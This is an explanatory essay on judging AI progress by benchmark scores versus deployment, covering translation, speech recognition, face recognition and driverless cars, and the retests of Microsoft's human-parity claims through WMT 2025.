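# Measuring AI progress by deployed applications and by benchmark results

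## What benchmarks, deployment and replacement of human work mean

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) judge its progress mainly by two kinds of evidence. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. The other is deployment, in which real users use a system for its intended purpose, outside any test. A system that scores well may find no buyers, while millions of people may use one despite its poor scores. Translation, speech recognition, face recognition and autonomous driving are good cases for comparing the two kinds of evidence because each has had both test results and customers for years.

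### The four applications

Professional translators, bilingual relatives and tourists with phrasebooks translated text before machines did. Free websites made machine translation a mass product; Google Translate opened in 2006. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), a survey of AI technologies for the European Commission, lays out a scale of how much of the work the machine does, from helping a human translator to translating any text well on its own. In between is post-editing, in which a machine drafts and a human translator corrects.

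Speech recognition turns spoken words into text or commands, work once done by typists, stenographers and telephone operators. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues trace it to Audrey, a Bell Labs machine of the 1950s that recognised spoken digits. By the 1980s a toy maker had put a crude version into a doll. The technology reached a mass public through phone assistants such as Apple's Siri in 2011.

A face recognition system finds a face in an image, reduces it to a set of measurements and computes how similar these are to measurements from stored photographs. If the similarity passes a threshold, which the operator can usually set, the system reports a match. Verification compares a face with one stored photograph, for example to unlock a phone. Identification searches for a face among many, for example on a watchlist of people the police want to find. Before these systems, border officers, security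 guards and detectives with albums of photographs compared the faces themselves. Face recognition became a mass product in the 2010s through photo tagging on social networks and phone unlocking, although phone unlocking replaced passcodes rather than human work.

An autonomous driving system steers, brakes and chooses its path with nobody at the wheel. Taxi and lorry drivers do this work for pay, and far more people do it unpaid in their own cars. Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened the first driverless taxi service in 2020, in a limited area. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, dates mass-scale deployment to 2025. It adds that the cars so far operate mostly in places with good weather, and that people off site can take over when necessary. Help from a distance when the software cannot decide what to do is called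 remote assistance.

A driving system's operating domain is the set of places, weather, road types and speeds in which it is allowed to work. Engineers call this the "operational design domain", and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, also includes time of day among the possible limits. The other three applications also have operating domains, though not by that name. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues accounted for such limits by grading each technology separately at each level of generality. They used NASA's nine-step readiness scale, which runs from a basic principle to a system proven in operation. Automatic translation got a nine for conveying the gist of a text but a one for high-quality translation of any text. Some of these 2022 grades are now out of date, but it is still worth asking what a technology is ready for.

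### How a benchmark works

The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying. A bench mark was a groove cut into a surface to hold a level support for the surveyor's rod, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies. An AI benchmark needs a test dataset and a metric. Each item in the dataset pairs an input with the desired output, and developers should keep the dataset separate from their training material. The metric is the rule that reduces a system's answers to a number.

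In speech recognition the inputs are recordings and the desired outputs are careful transcripts. The usual metric is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where *S* counts wrong words, *D* missing words, *I* added words and *N* the words actually spoken. Say a passenger tells a driver to "take the second left after the bridge", seven words. A transcript that drops the last "the" has a word error rate of one in seven. So does a transcript that puts "right" for "left". The score treats the two alike; the driver would not.

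Once someone has built a benchmark's dataset, running the benchmark takes little more than computing time. Developers can therefore repeat it throughout a system's development, and anyone can compare the results because every system is tested on the same items. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, recommends automated benchmarks for much the same reasons to organisations short of time, expertise or money. It also says that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

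One limit of benchmarks is that automatic marking requires answers a computer can check. Computer code suits this well because it can be run and tested. A sales email is harder to mark because, as the computer scientist Lydia Chilton pointed out in Communications of the ACM's *How Do You Measure AI?*, it may read just as a good one should and still get no reply. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reports that scores often depend heavily on the wording of the request, the software around the model and the computing power used for each answer, and all of these may differ in the product customers get.

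*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) explains that a benchmark measures an abstract ability indirectly, so someone has to define the ability and argue that the test items capture it. Researchers call this construct validity. For example, passing the bar exam shows that a model has a good deal of legal knowledge, but it gives little evidence of whether the model could handle a client's case.

Many benchmarks also come with a human baseline, the score that people get on the same items. Stanford HAI uses these baselines to put very different tests on one chart. It expresses the best model's result each year as a percentage of the human score, so 105% means 5% better than people. The comparison depends heavily on who those people were, including whether they were experts, and on how long they had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, calls for the number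 of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under. Few reports give close to this much detail. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text, and found a human baseline in 49 of them, only one of which stated a time limit.

Human parity is the claim that a system scores as well as people on a stated test, judged in a stated way. Whether a system reaches parity depends largely on the method of judging. The Microsoft paper *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) first defines parity intuitively, as a bilingual person judging the machine's translation equivalent to a human's, and then adopts a statistical definition. Bilingual raters saw a source text with one translation and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately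 it conveyed the meaning. The machine reached parity if its scores over the whole test set did not differ significantly from those of the human translations.

Parity in this sense means failing to find a difference, so a small test or careless raters would make it easier to reach. Hassan and colleagues noted that their definition does not imply an error-free translation, and that a result on one test set does not automatically carry over to other subjects or languages. The definition also does not specify which human translations the machine must match. *Achieving Human Parity* used particular ones, and *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) showed that this choice can change the result. For one set of German news texts that two professionals had each translated, the claim of parity held for the worse translation but not for the better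 one.

### What deployment indicators count

A deployment indicator is a number drawn from use. Such numbers fall into four kinds, and the kinds answer different questions.

| Kind of indicator | Translation | Speech recognition | Face recognition | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of use | words translated | hours transcribed | faces scanned | rides given |
| Field performance | corrections in post-editing | wrong words in live transcripts | false alerts and misses | crashes per mile |
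| Money | revenue from translation software | subscriptions | police and airport contracts | fares |
| Human labour saved | translators' hours | typists' hours | officers' hours | drivers' hours |

Volume of use is the easiest measure to get, and also the one most easily overinterpreted. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, matched hundreds of thousands of work-related chatbot conversations to a US government list of occupational tasks. They warn that a task's presence in the chats does not show that the AI could do it reliably, because the user may have been experimenting or may have supervised every step. A count of users also treats someone who tried a tool once the same as someone who works in it all day. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) therefore proposes tracking how often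 people use AI tools and for which tasks, as well as the share of people who use them at all.

Field performance is how often a deployed system succeeds or fails under the conditions it meets in use. It is the measure most like a benchmark score, but there is no answer key to check the results against. For example, police using facial recognition can count false alerts, in which the system names the wrong person, once an officer has checked them. They usually have no record of misses, in which the system fails to recognise somebody on the watchlist, because the person walks on.

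Revenue shows that somebody values a product enough to pay for it, but it can fall while use grows if prices drop, and a free translation app may bring in almost nothing directly. Of the four measures, labour saved is the closest to measuring replacement, but it is also the hardest to establish because it requires estimating how many hours staff would have worked without the machine.

### From test score to changed work

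In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from innovation (making products), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use one) and diffusion (the wider spread of use through society). Each stage needs its own measure. In slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan measures invention with benchmarks, innovation with trials of how much a product helps professionals, adoption with surveys, and diffusion with economic indicators.

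Separating performance on tests from performance in use gives five stages: test scores, performance in use, products, adoption, and changes in human work. The stages don't strictly follow this order, because developers learn a lot about performance in use from products already on sale. A gain at one stage may not lead to a gain at the next.

The standard cautionary example of the gap between test scores and field performance is a tool from Epic, a maker of hospital software, that was meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Past records contained that information, but a useful warning has to come before the prescription.

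Good field performance does not guarantee a product either. By 2022 operators had tried face recognition in bus stations, airports and stadiums, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found few such projects in Europe and the US. The obstacles there were legal and political as well as technical, since systems for crowded public places needed prior approval and some authorities had banned them.

Many people can also use a product without using it for much of their work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it was used in at most 3.5% of working hours. Benchmarks don't help detect such limited use. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that they provide little evidence of whether people adopt a tool, work around it or ignore it.

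Deployment can come decades before large gains, as it did with electric motors in factories. The gains came after factory owners rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. *The Iceberg Index* (2025), a study of how exposed American jobs are to AI, takes a similarly cautious approach. It catalogues more than 13,000 AI tools already in production and does not use the benchmark scores of the newest models.

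### Three senses of replacing human work

Replacement means that a machine now does work that a person once did, with no person involved in doing it. Using a tool to do the same work faster is assistance rather than replacement. Even under this definition, "AI has replaced translators" could mean at least three things.

Replacement of human work could mean that AI has taken over a task. For example, a traveller in Lisbon can use a phone to translate a question about whether the soup contains meat. The phone completes the task without an interpreter, the stakes are low, and a clumsy translation is good enough.

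Replacement of human work could mean that machines now handle most of the volume of a service. Suppose a country's translators produce ten million words a year, and its residents start using free apps to translate another ninety million words of menus, reviews and messages that nobody would have paid a translator to do. Machines then do 90% of the translation, but the translators are as busy as before. The machine share alone therefore doesn't show how much human work has been lost, if any.

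Replacement of human work could also mean that AI has replaced jobs. Consider a staff translator at an exporting firm who mainly translates contracts. A mistranslated liability clause could cost the firm more than the translator's salary, so the machine writes a draft and the translator edits it. The job may also include advising on terminology and phoning a lawyer about an ambiguous sentence. Narayanan describes jobs as bundles of tasks, some of which AI automates, but doubts that even this description goes far enough. His example is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, yet the profession is projected to grow for decades. Narayanan does not think any identified skill at which radiologists still beat AI explains this growth.

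However, jobs can be lost before work is fully automated. If post-editing doubles a translator's speed and the firm has no more contracts than before, it may cut a job even though a human still checks every page. The firm may hire instead if cheaper translation leads it to sell in ten new countries.

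## Whether a product in use is evidence of AI progress

When a driverless taxi service opens in another city, or a phone maker adds live translation, people often take it as a sign that AI has advanced. Whether they are right depends on whether they mean AI applications or the methods behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that people read benchmark scores, which track methods, as if they tracked applications. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a product's popularity as a measure of methods. A popular product is direct evidence that an application works well enough for somebody to keep using it, but only indirect evidence about the methods underneath, which may be decades old. In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 applications that make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as scoring criminal or insurance risk. Most ran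 on simple statistical models with a few hand-picked inputs, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. Counting these applications would have revealed very little about AI research, even though they were widely used.

### The case for counting deployment

Users expose failures that tests miss, because a test can only include situations its designers thought of. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers had not expected conversations longer than a handful of turns. They also suspect that Google did not test its Gemini image generator on historical figures before release. Paying users are especially useful critics because they can cancel. If a product keeps its customers for years, they can presumably tolerate its remaining failures.

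Continued use of a product is evidence only about failures that users can see. Someone dictating a message notices a wrong word at once, and a passenger notices a car stuck at a junction, but a traveller who can't read Japanese can't tell when a translated menu is wrong. Continued use is therefore better evidence of quality in dictation and driving than in translation for people who know only one of the languages.

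A product also has to be reliable, whereas a benchmark score is usually an average. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "capability-reliability gap" for the difference between doing a task often and doing it dependably. If a system gets each step of a ten-step job right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it finishes the whole job without a mistake only about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Few firms would leave such a system unsupervised, even though its 95% score would look excellent on a test of single steps.

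A product that sells at a price covering its costs also shows that the AI is economical to use, which most benchmarks don't measure. A developer seeking a record score can spend almost any amount on computing power, but a customer compares the price with the wage of a person doing the same work. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil 2025), an essay for the research group Epoch AI, cites an estimate that only 23% of the tasks that computer vision could automate would be worth automating at current costs.

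It is hard to overfit a system to real use. A system overfits when it does well on the kind of examples its developers prepared it for and badly on others. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars AI companies spend on doctors, PhDs and other experts, who write questions and example answers aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. Customers bring new requests every day, so nobody can write all the answers beforehand.

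Companies can still overfit to a market. Patel describes a supply chain of firms that build environments where models practice using a web browser or Excel. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants help with Excel. Observers are misled only if they assume that a model good at Excel could learn an unfamiliar office program by itself, as a new employee would.

### Other reasons why products spread

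Cheaper hardware can spread a product whose AI has hardly changed. Dictation on a phone needs a decent microphone, a fast chip and often a data connection, and all of these became cheaper for reasons that had little to do with speech research. But costs also fall when researchers get the same accuracy from a smaller model, which is AI progress. User numbers can rise for either reason, so to separate the two, one has to hold quality fixed and ask what made it cheaper.

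Subsidy raises a similar problem. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI reached 53% adoption in three years, but also that most of the tools are free or close to it, so their adoption doesn't show that anyone would pay enough to cover their costs. The tools may still be useful. The same report estimates that the yearly US consumer surplus from generative AI, meaning the value people get beyond what they pay, reached $172 billion by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier. Subsidy therefore weakens deployment as evidence of low cost more than as evidence of usefulness.

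Governments can also spread a technology or stop it. AI100, a long-running Stanford study of the field, reported in 2021 that people in China used face recognition for everything from security to payment, and that there were very recent moves to pull back. Pulling back would reduce use without making the algorithms less accurate. But permission sometimes depends on performance. Narayanan and Kapoor think the driverless-taxi company Cruise fell behind Waymo in large part because it lost its licence, and they describe its safety record as worse. Where a regulator can and does withdraw permission after accidents, staying in business is some evidence of safety, but a law that simply requires an agency to buy a system provides no such evidence.

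A company can make its task easier by restricting the operating domain, for example by running driverless taxis in a sunny city with wide streets and mapping every kerb. Success there may owe as much to the choice of city as to the software. But outsiders can often see the domain grow, as when the taxis start to run in heavy rain or on motorways. If the error rate stays level while the domain grows, the system has improved, even if the number of rides has not changed.

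Hidden human labour is a harder problem. A firm may sell "automatic" transcripts that typists have corrected, and remote staff assist driverless taxis. The customer sees only the finished transcript or the completed ride. The amount of human help per hour of speech or per mile would show how much of the work the machine does, and a fall in that amount at constant quality would be good evidence of progress. But a company that markets its product as automatic has little reason to publish the figure.

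The remaining objection is that a narrow product may be weak evidence of progress in AI generally. MIT Technology Review's *Progress in AI isn't as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017) reported the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's view that image classification and voice recognition had advanced remarkably. It added that systems trained for these tasks could do little else and could not adapt if the task changed slightly. This objection was strong for products of that period but is weaker for products built on general models. Narayanan and Kapoor say that large language models have made translation applications relatively trivial to develop. A translation app today may therefore be little more than an interface to a model that also writes code and answers medical questions.

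Many products contain far more than a model. The software around a social media recommender system can run to about a million lines of code. In AI research, the "bitter lesson" is that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for methods but think it has never come close to being true of product development. How much a product shows about general ability therefore depends on how much of its success came from a general model rather than from engineers working on that one product.

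### Why benchmark scores lack natural units

Deployment is more interesting as evidence of AI progress because a percentage point on a benchmark does not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. On most benchmarks, the score is the share of tasks a system completes, so what a percentage point represents depends on how many tasks of each kind the designers chose to include.

A translation test might contain 70 sentences from weather reports and 30 from contracts. If systems master the weather reports in one year and the contracts in the next, the score goes from 0 to 70 to 100, and progress appears to slow down. With 30 weather sentences and 70 contract sentences, the same systems would score 0, 30 and 100, and progress would appear to speed up. The later system scores higher than the earlier one on both versions, but the shape of the curve depends on the mix of sentences,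 and so does any claim that a system is "halfway" to human ability. The ranking can also depend on the mix if one system is better at contracts and another at weather reports.

Averaging many benchmarks helps only if their distortions cancel out, and they may not, because designers tend to favour tasks that a computer can mark. Some measures have clearer units. Word error rate, for example, measures errors per word, so an editor can convert it into an expected number of corrections per page. Deployment indicators also have clear units, such as rides, miles and dollars, but a company can double its rides by buying twice as many cars, without any improvement in its AI. Benchmark points are a vaguer unit than rides, but they come closer to measuring AI progress.

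People who work with AI models seem to know that benchmark scores are better for ranking models than for measuring their abilities. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in the US in September 2024, eight of them in product work, eight in research and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but few read a score as an absolute measure of a model's ability.

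For the researchers, a better relative score was often enough. One said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. In the experience of the product and policy people, a poor score could stop a model, but releasing one took more than a good score. One product researcher got nervous whenever colleagues called a model launchable because of a benchmark, since nobody can know in advance how people will use it. Another interviewee, who built benchmarks for particular industries, found it hard to interpret a legal test on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. It was unclear whether that is good enough or a firm should wait for 95% or 99%, and whether the answer changes if people score 60%.

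Speech recognition fared better than most fields, which Hardy and colleagues attribute to the word error rate matching the goal of recognising speech. Even so, one interviewee who was happy with speech benchmarks would ideally have asked speakers of every language to spend a couple of hours trying to break the model.

The sample was small, and the team found its interviewees partly through professional networks and social media. The interviews also predate the current generation of models. The finding that people use scores to rank models looks secure, since every interviewee agreed on it. The claim that bad scores block deployment but good scores are not enough to permit it is less certain. The team tagged only three of the 521 passages it extracted from the transcripts as describing a decision on whether to use a model for a given purpose based on benchmark results. One software developer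 said they had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide against launching one, because of a benchmark.

### Whether slow deployment shows slow progress

A successful product can be evidence of progress even if the lack of one is not evidence of stagnation. Narayanan and Kapoor think methods, applications and adoption advance at different speeds because each has its own obstacles. They compare AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, with self-driving cars. Both improved through a feedback loop. Better driving software let cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data for improving the software. AlphaZero needed only a few hours, but the cars needed over two decades because safety limited how much developers could expand the driving in each round.

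Less dangerous work also has obstacles to deployment. Much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads, and firms may not want to share sensitive data with an AI company. A developer may therefore have to repeat the feedback loop in each industry, or even each firm. On this view, methods can improve quickly for years while few products appear.

Patel took nearly the opposite position in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calling the appeal to slow diffusion "cope for missing capabilities". Following the researcher Steven Byrnes, Patel argued that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately, and that an AI with the abilities of a human worker should be even easier to take on. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company could copy a model that had already worked well instead of risking a bad hire. If such models existed, firms would pay trillions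 of dollars a year for them. Since firms do not, Patel concluded that the models lacked important abilities, above all the ability to learn on the job.

Patel illustrated the point with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thought the researcher had missed why people are worth hiring. Laboratories prepare their slides differently, and new small tasks keep coming up, but a person can learn to handle these without anyone building a training pipeline for each one.

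The immigrant comparison is strongest for work that requires no licence. A newcomer can start translating business letters on the day they arrive but usually needs a licence to drive a taxi. Driverless cars also need permits. Slow adoption of AI by translation firms is therefore better evidence that AI lacks the necessary abilities than slow expansion of driverless taxis.

Patel's argument is also about how capable models are at a given moment, and a model can fall well short of a human worker while improving very fast. Patel has since come to believe that models are doing both. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, partly because of its progress in areas where answers can be verified. Later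 that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still maintained that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, and rejected the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all white-collar work.

Erdil gives a different reason not to infer too much from present products, which is that the most important future uses may be impossible for current systems. In their influential 2013 study of which jobs computers might take over, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that computers would do well at tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules. Deep learning then produced systems that did many tasks without anyone writing, or even understanding, the rules. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do that left out programming, mathematics, image generation and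 answering questions, all of which seemed central by 2025.

Erdil finds the same weakness in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by only 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu starts with the 20% of US tasks, weighted by wages, that language models might affect, and assumes that automation would be profitable for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Labour costs on these tasks fall by 30%, and since labour is half of the total cost, the total falls by 15%. Output per unit of cost therefore rises by 1/0.85 − 1, or about 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives roughly 0.8%, close to the published figure. Erdil calls this a reasonable estimate for a technology that amounts to better language models, but not for AI that learns to do new kinds of work.

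Erdil instead starts from the human brain, which shows that a task is possible with a certain amount of computation, and asks when AI developers might find algorithms as good. This gives a rough 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, before adjustments that would raise it. But it assumes that every order of magnitude of search effort, up to an enormous limit, is equally likely to be the amount needed. Erdil also does not expect everything to change at once. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040.

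Erdil also grants that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks that AI already does with at least minimal competence. Translation, speech recognition, face recognition and driving all passed that point long ago, so their deployment records are a sensible basis for near-term forecasts. These records are a poorer guide to the parts of a job that AI does not yet do, such as negotiating the wording of a translated contract.

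### The AI effect

Counts of deployed AI also depend on what people call AI. AI100's *Defining AI* (2016) describes the "AI effect", in which people get used to a technology in everyday life, stop thinking of it as AI, and apply the name to newer technology. The things people still call AI are therefore disproportionately new or unreliable, and anyone who judges the field by them will conclude that AI never becomes an established part of everyday life.

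Many people use speech recognition without thinking of it as AI. Maese's *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* reports on a Gallup survey of nearly 4,000 US adults in late 2024. Only 36% said they had used a product with AI in the past week, but when asked about six specific kinds of product, 99% said they had used at least one. Half of the adults had used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa, as had 35% of those who said they had not used AI. A survey that asks only about "AI" would therefore miss much of the use of speech recognition. However, the 99% figure overstates AI use, because the list included streaming services and weather apps, in which AI may play only a small part.

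A change in the wording of a survey question can also create an apparent trend. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began to ask about any business function, and measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new wording rather than to a sudden rise in AI use. The new question covered uses in marketing, finance and administration that the old one had left out.

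A simple remedy is to choose the tasks first and then count the machines that do them, whatever those machines are called. People can still change their minds later about what success on those tasks means. Patel admits that in 2020 a model as good as Google's Gemini 3 would have seemed certain to automate half of all knowledge work. It did not, so Patel thinks it reasonable to conclude that such work requires more than people had realised. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to climbers who reach what they took for the summit and see a higher one behind it. The climbers have still made progress, even though they misjudged the height of the mountain.

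### How much a launch should change the odds

A made-up example shows how to weigh a deployment. Suppose a driverless taxi service opens in one city, and there are two possible explanations. Under "broad progress", driving software has improved in ways that would help almost anywhere. Under "local engineering", the company has got its cars to work in this city through detailed maps and special rules for awkward junctions. An observer who starts with even odds can update them with Bayes' rule:

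$$\frac{P(\text{broad}\mid E)}{P(\text{local}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{broad})}{P(\text{local})} \times \frac{P(E\mid\text{broad})}{P(E\mid\text{local})}$$

Here *E* is the evidence, and the last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the launch had a probability of 0.6 given broad progress and 0.4 given local engineering only, the ratio is 1.5, and a 50% probability of broad progress rises to 60%. The change is small because a determined company might well have managed the launch either way.

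Now suppose the service spreads to several new cities with little local work. If the probability of this is 0.5 given broad progress and 0.1 given local engineering, the likelihood ratio is 5, which raises the probability of broad progress from 50% to 83%. If those two probabilities already take the launch into account, combining the spread with the launch gives a ratio of 7.5 and a probability of 88%.

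This conclusion depends heavily on the company having done little local work. If it had spent a year mapping each city and writing new rules for it, local engineering would explain the spread almost as well. With 0.4 in place of 0.1, the probability rises from 50% to only 56%. The same reasoning applies to other features of a deployment. A fall in human help per mile and a move into snow without more crashes are both informative, because neither is likely if the company has merely tuned its cars to one place. A million new users attracted by free rides would be about equally likely under both explanations, so they should hardly change the odds.

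A single disappointing product should not change people's views of AI progress much. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they were surprised when interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, apparently in part because the model had disappointed people. They asked how reliable people's evidence could have been if one update to one product was enough to change their minds.

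The example also shows how the dispute over slow deployment affects the weight of a failure to spread. If the taxi service has a 0.5 chance of failing to spread given broad progress and a 0.9 chance given local engineering, its failure lowers the probability of broad progress from 50% to 36%. Someone who agrees with Patel that capable AI spreads quickly might put the chance of spreading under broad progress at 0.9, and failure would then lower the probability to 10%. Someone who expects permits and caution to hold back even excellent software might put that chance at 0.2, and failure would lower the probability only to 47%. A 0.9 chance of spreading is easier to defend for a translation app, which can enter a new country without asking a regulator, than for a driverless taxi.

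## Benchmark scores in translation and speech recognition, and the claims of human parity

Microsoft researchers reported in 2016 that their software had matched people at transcribing telephone conversations, and in 2018 that it had matched them at translating Chinese news into English. Both claims of human parity rested on benchmark scores. Within months, other researchers repeated each comparison with different people or different material and found that the software no longer matched people. Software has improved a great deal since then, and the best translation systems now score higher than professional translators in some languages and lower in others, though the results still seem to depend partly on who does the scoring.

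### How to score a translation

A recording has more or less one correct transcript, but a sentence has many good translations. BLEU, an automatic measure that Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM published in 2002, compares the machine's output with a translation that a person made beforehand, called the reference. It counts how many of the machine's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences also occur in the reference, and combines the four proportions:

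$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here *p₁* is the share of single words that match, *p₂* the share of pairs, and so on. BP is a penalty for output shorter than the reference, and equals 1 otherwise.

Suppose the reference translation is "The minister said the bridge will not open before March", and a machine writes "now" instead of "not". Nine of its ten words match, as do seven of nine pairs, five of eight triples and three of seven four-word sequences. The BLEU score is 0.66, usually written as 66, which is very high for a translation that reverses the meaning. A second machine writes "According to the minister the bridge stays closed until March". This is correct, but it shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so the basic formula gives it zero. BLEU's inventors meant it for whole test sets, where such errors in scoring partly cancel out, but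 they don't cancel out if one system habitually paraphrases and another keeps to the wording that translators usually choose.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) relies instead on human annotators, ideally professional translators, who mark each faulty stretch of text and give it a category and a severity. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formula, which deducts five points for a major error and one for a minor error. The sentence with "now" would lose five points and the paraphrase probably none.

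MQM is slow, and even its core version has 36 subcategories of error. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) therefore mostly uses a simpler method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), in its yearly competition. Raters mark minor and major errors without sorting them into types, then score the passage from 0 to 100. A score of 66 means that the translation keeps most of the meaning.

### Microsoft's 2018 translation claim and its retests

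Hassan and colleagues tested their system on Chinese news from WMT's 2017 competition. By their statistical definition of parity, described earlier, it matched professional translations, and it was significantly better than translations by non-professionals recruited online. Bilingual crowd workers scored the translations one sentence at a time.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the claim by asking professional translators to compare machine and human translations directly for adequacy (whether the meaning came across) and fluency (whether the English read well). The translators had no clear preference on the adequacy of isolated sentences, but they preferred the human translation when they read whole documents. Some mistakes can't be detected from a single sentence. If an article mentions a ministry four times, a machine that translates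 each sentence separately may give it four different names, each acceptable, which will confuse only someone reading the whole article.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that about half of the "Chinese" test sentences were themselves translations from English. Translated prose tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations scored higher than the machine's. Professional translators also saw a bigger gap between the human and machine translations than non-experts did.

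This last result held up in a much larger study. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), professional translators with access to the full documents used MQM to mark errors in the best output from WMT's 2020 competition. They clearly preferred the human translations and ranked the systems quite differently from the crowd workers whose scores had decided the competition. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) had already drawn on the retests to recommend that evaluators hire professional translators as raters, show them whole documents, ask about fluency as well as adequacy, and use texts first written in the source language.

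### Human and machine translation at WMT in 2025

WMT had adopted much of this advice by 2025. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from documents originally written in the source language, most of them recent. For news, speech and social media, the organisers also picked texts that a separate model predicted would be hard to translate. Raters saw each passage in context, along with any accompanying video or screenshot.

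The machines did much better than in 2018, even though these conditions are harder for them. Professional agencies had supplied human translations for 15 of the language pairs that people rated. The human version came first or joint first in only six of the 15. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest system overall, equalled or beat the human version in ten. The table gives ESA scores for ten of the pairs.

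| Translation | Human | Best machine |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
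| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The size of the language explains some of this, because there is far less Icelandic or Estonian text to train on than Russian or German. But human translators came first in Japanese and shared first place in Korean, and neither is a small language.

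The choice of raters may explain more. According to Kocmi and colleagues, professional translators or linguists rated six of the 15 pairs, and the human translation came first or joint first in all of those except Chinese. Paid crowd workers, or a university's mixed group of linguists, researchers and students, rated the other nine, and the human translation came first only in Egyptian Arabic. The languages differ between the two groups, so this doesn't prove that the raters decided the outcome, but the retests of the 2018 claim would lead one to expect this pattern. Some panels were also tiny, and a single person rated all of the Czech-to-German output, where the machine's lead was among the largest.

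A researcher with experience as a translator reviewed the Serbian results and found that raters had missed invented words and marked correct passages as wrong. The researcher then rated 40 documents again. Gemini still clearly beat the human translation, which was about level with two other systems. But the human translation had slightly more passages that the researcher admired as especially idiomatic, covering about 4% of the words against 3.5% for Gemini.

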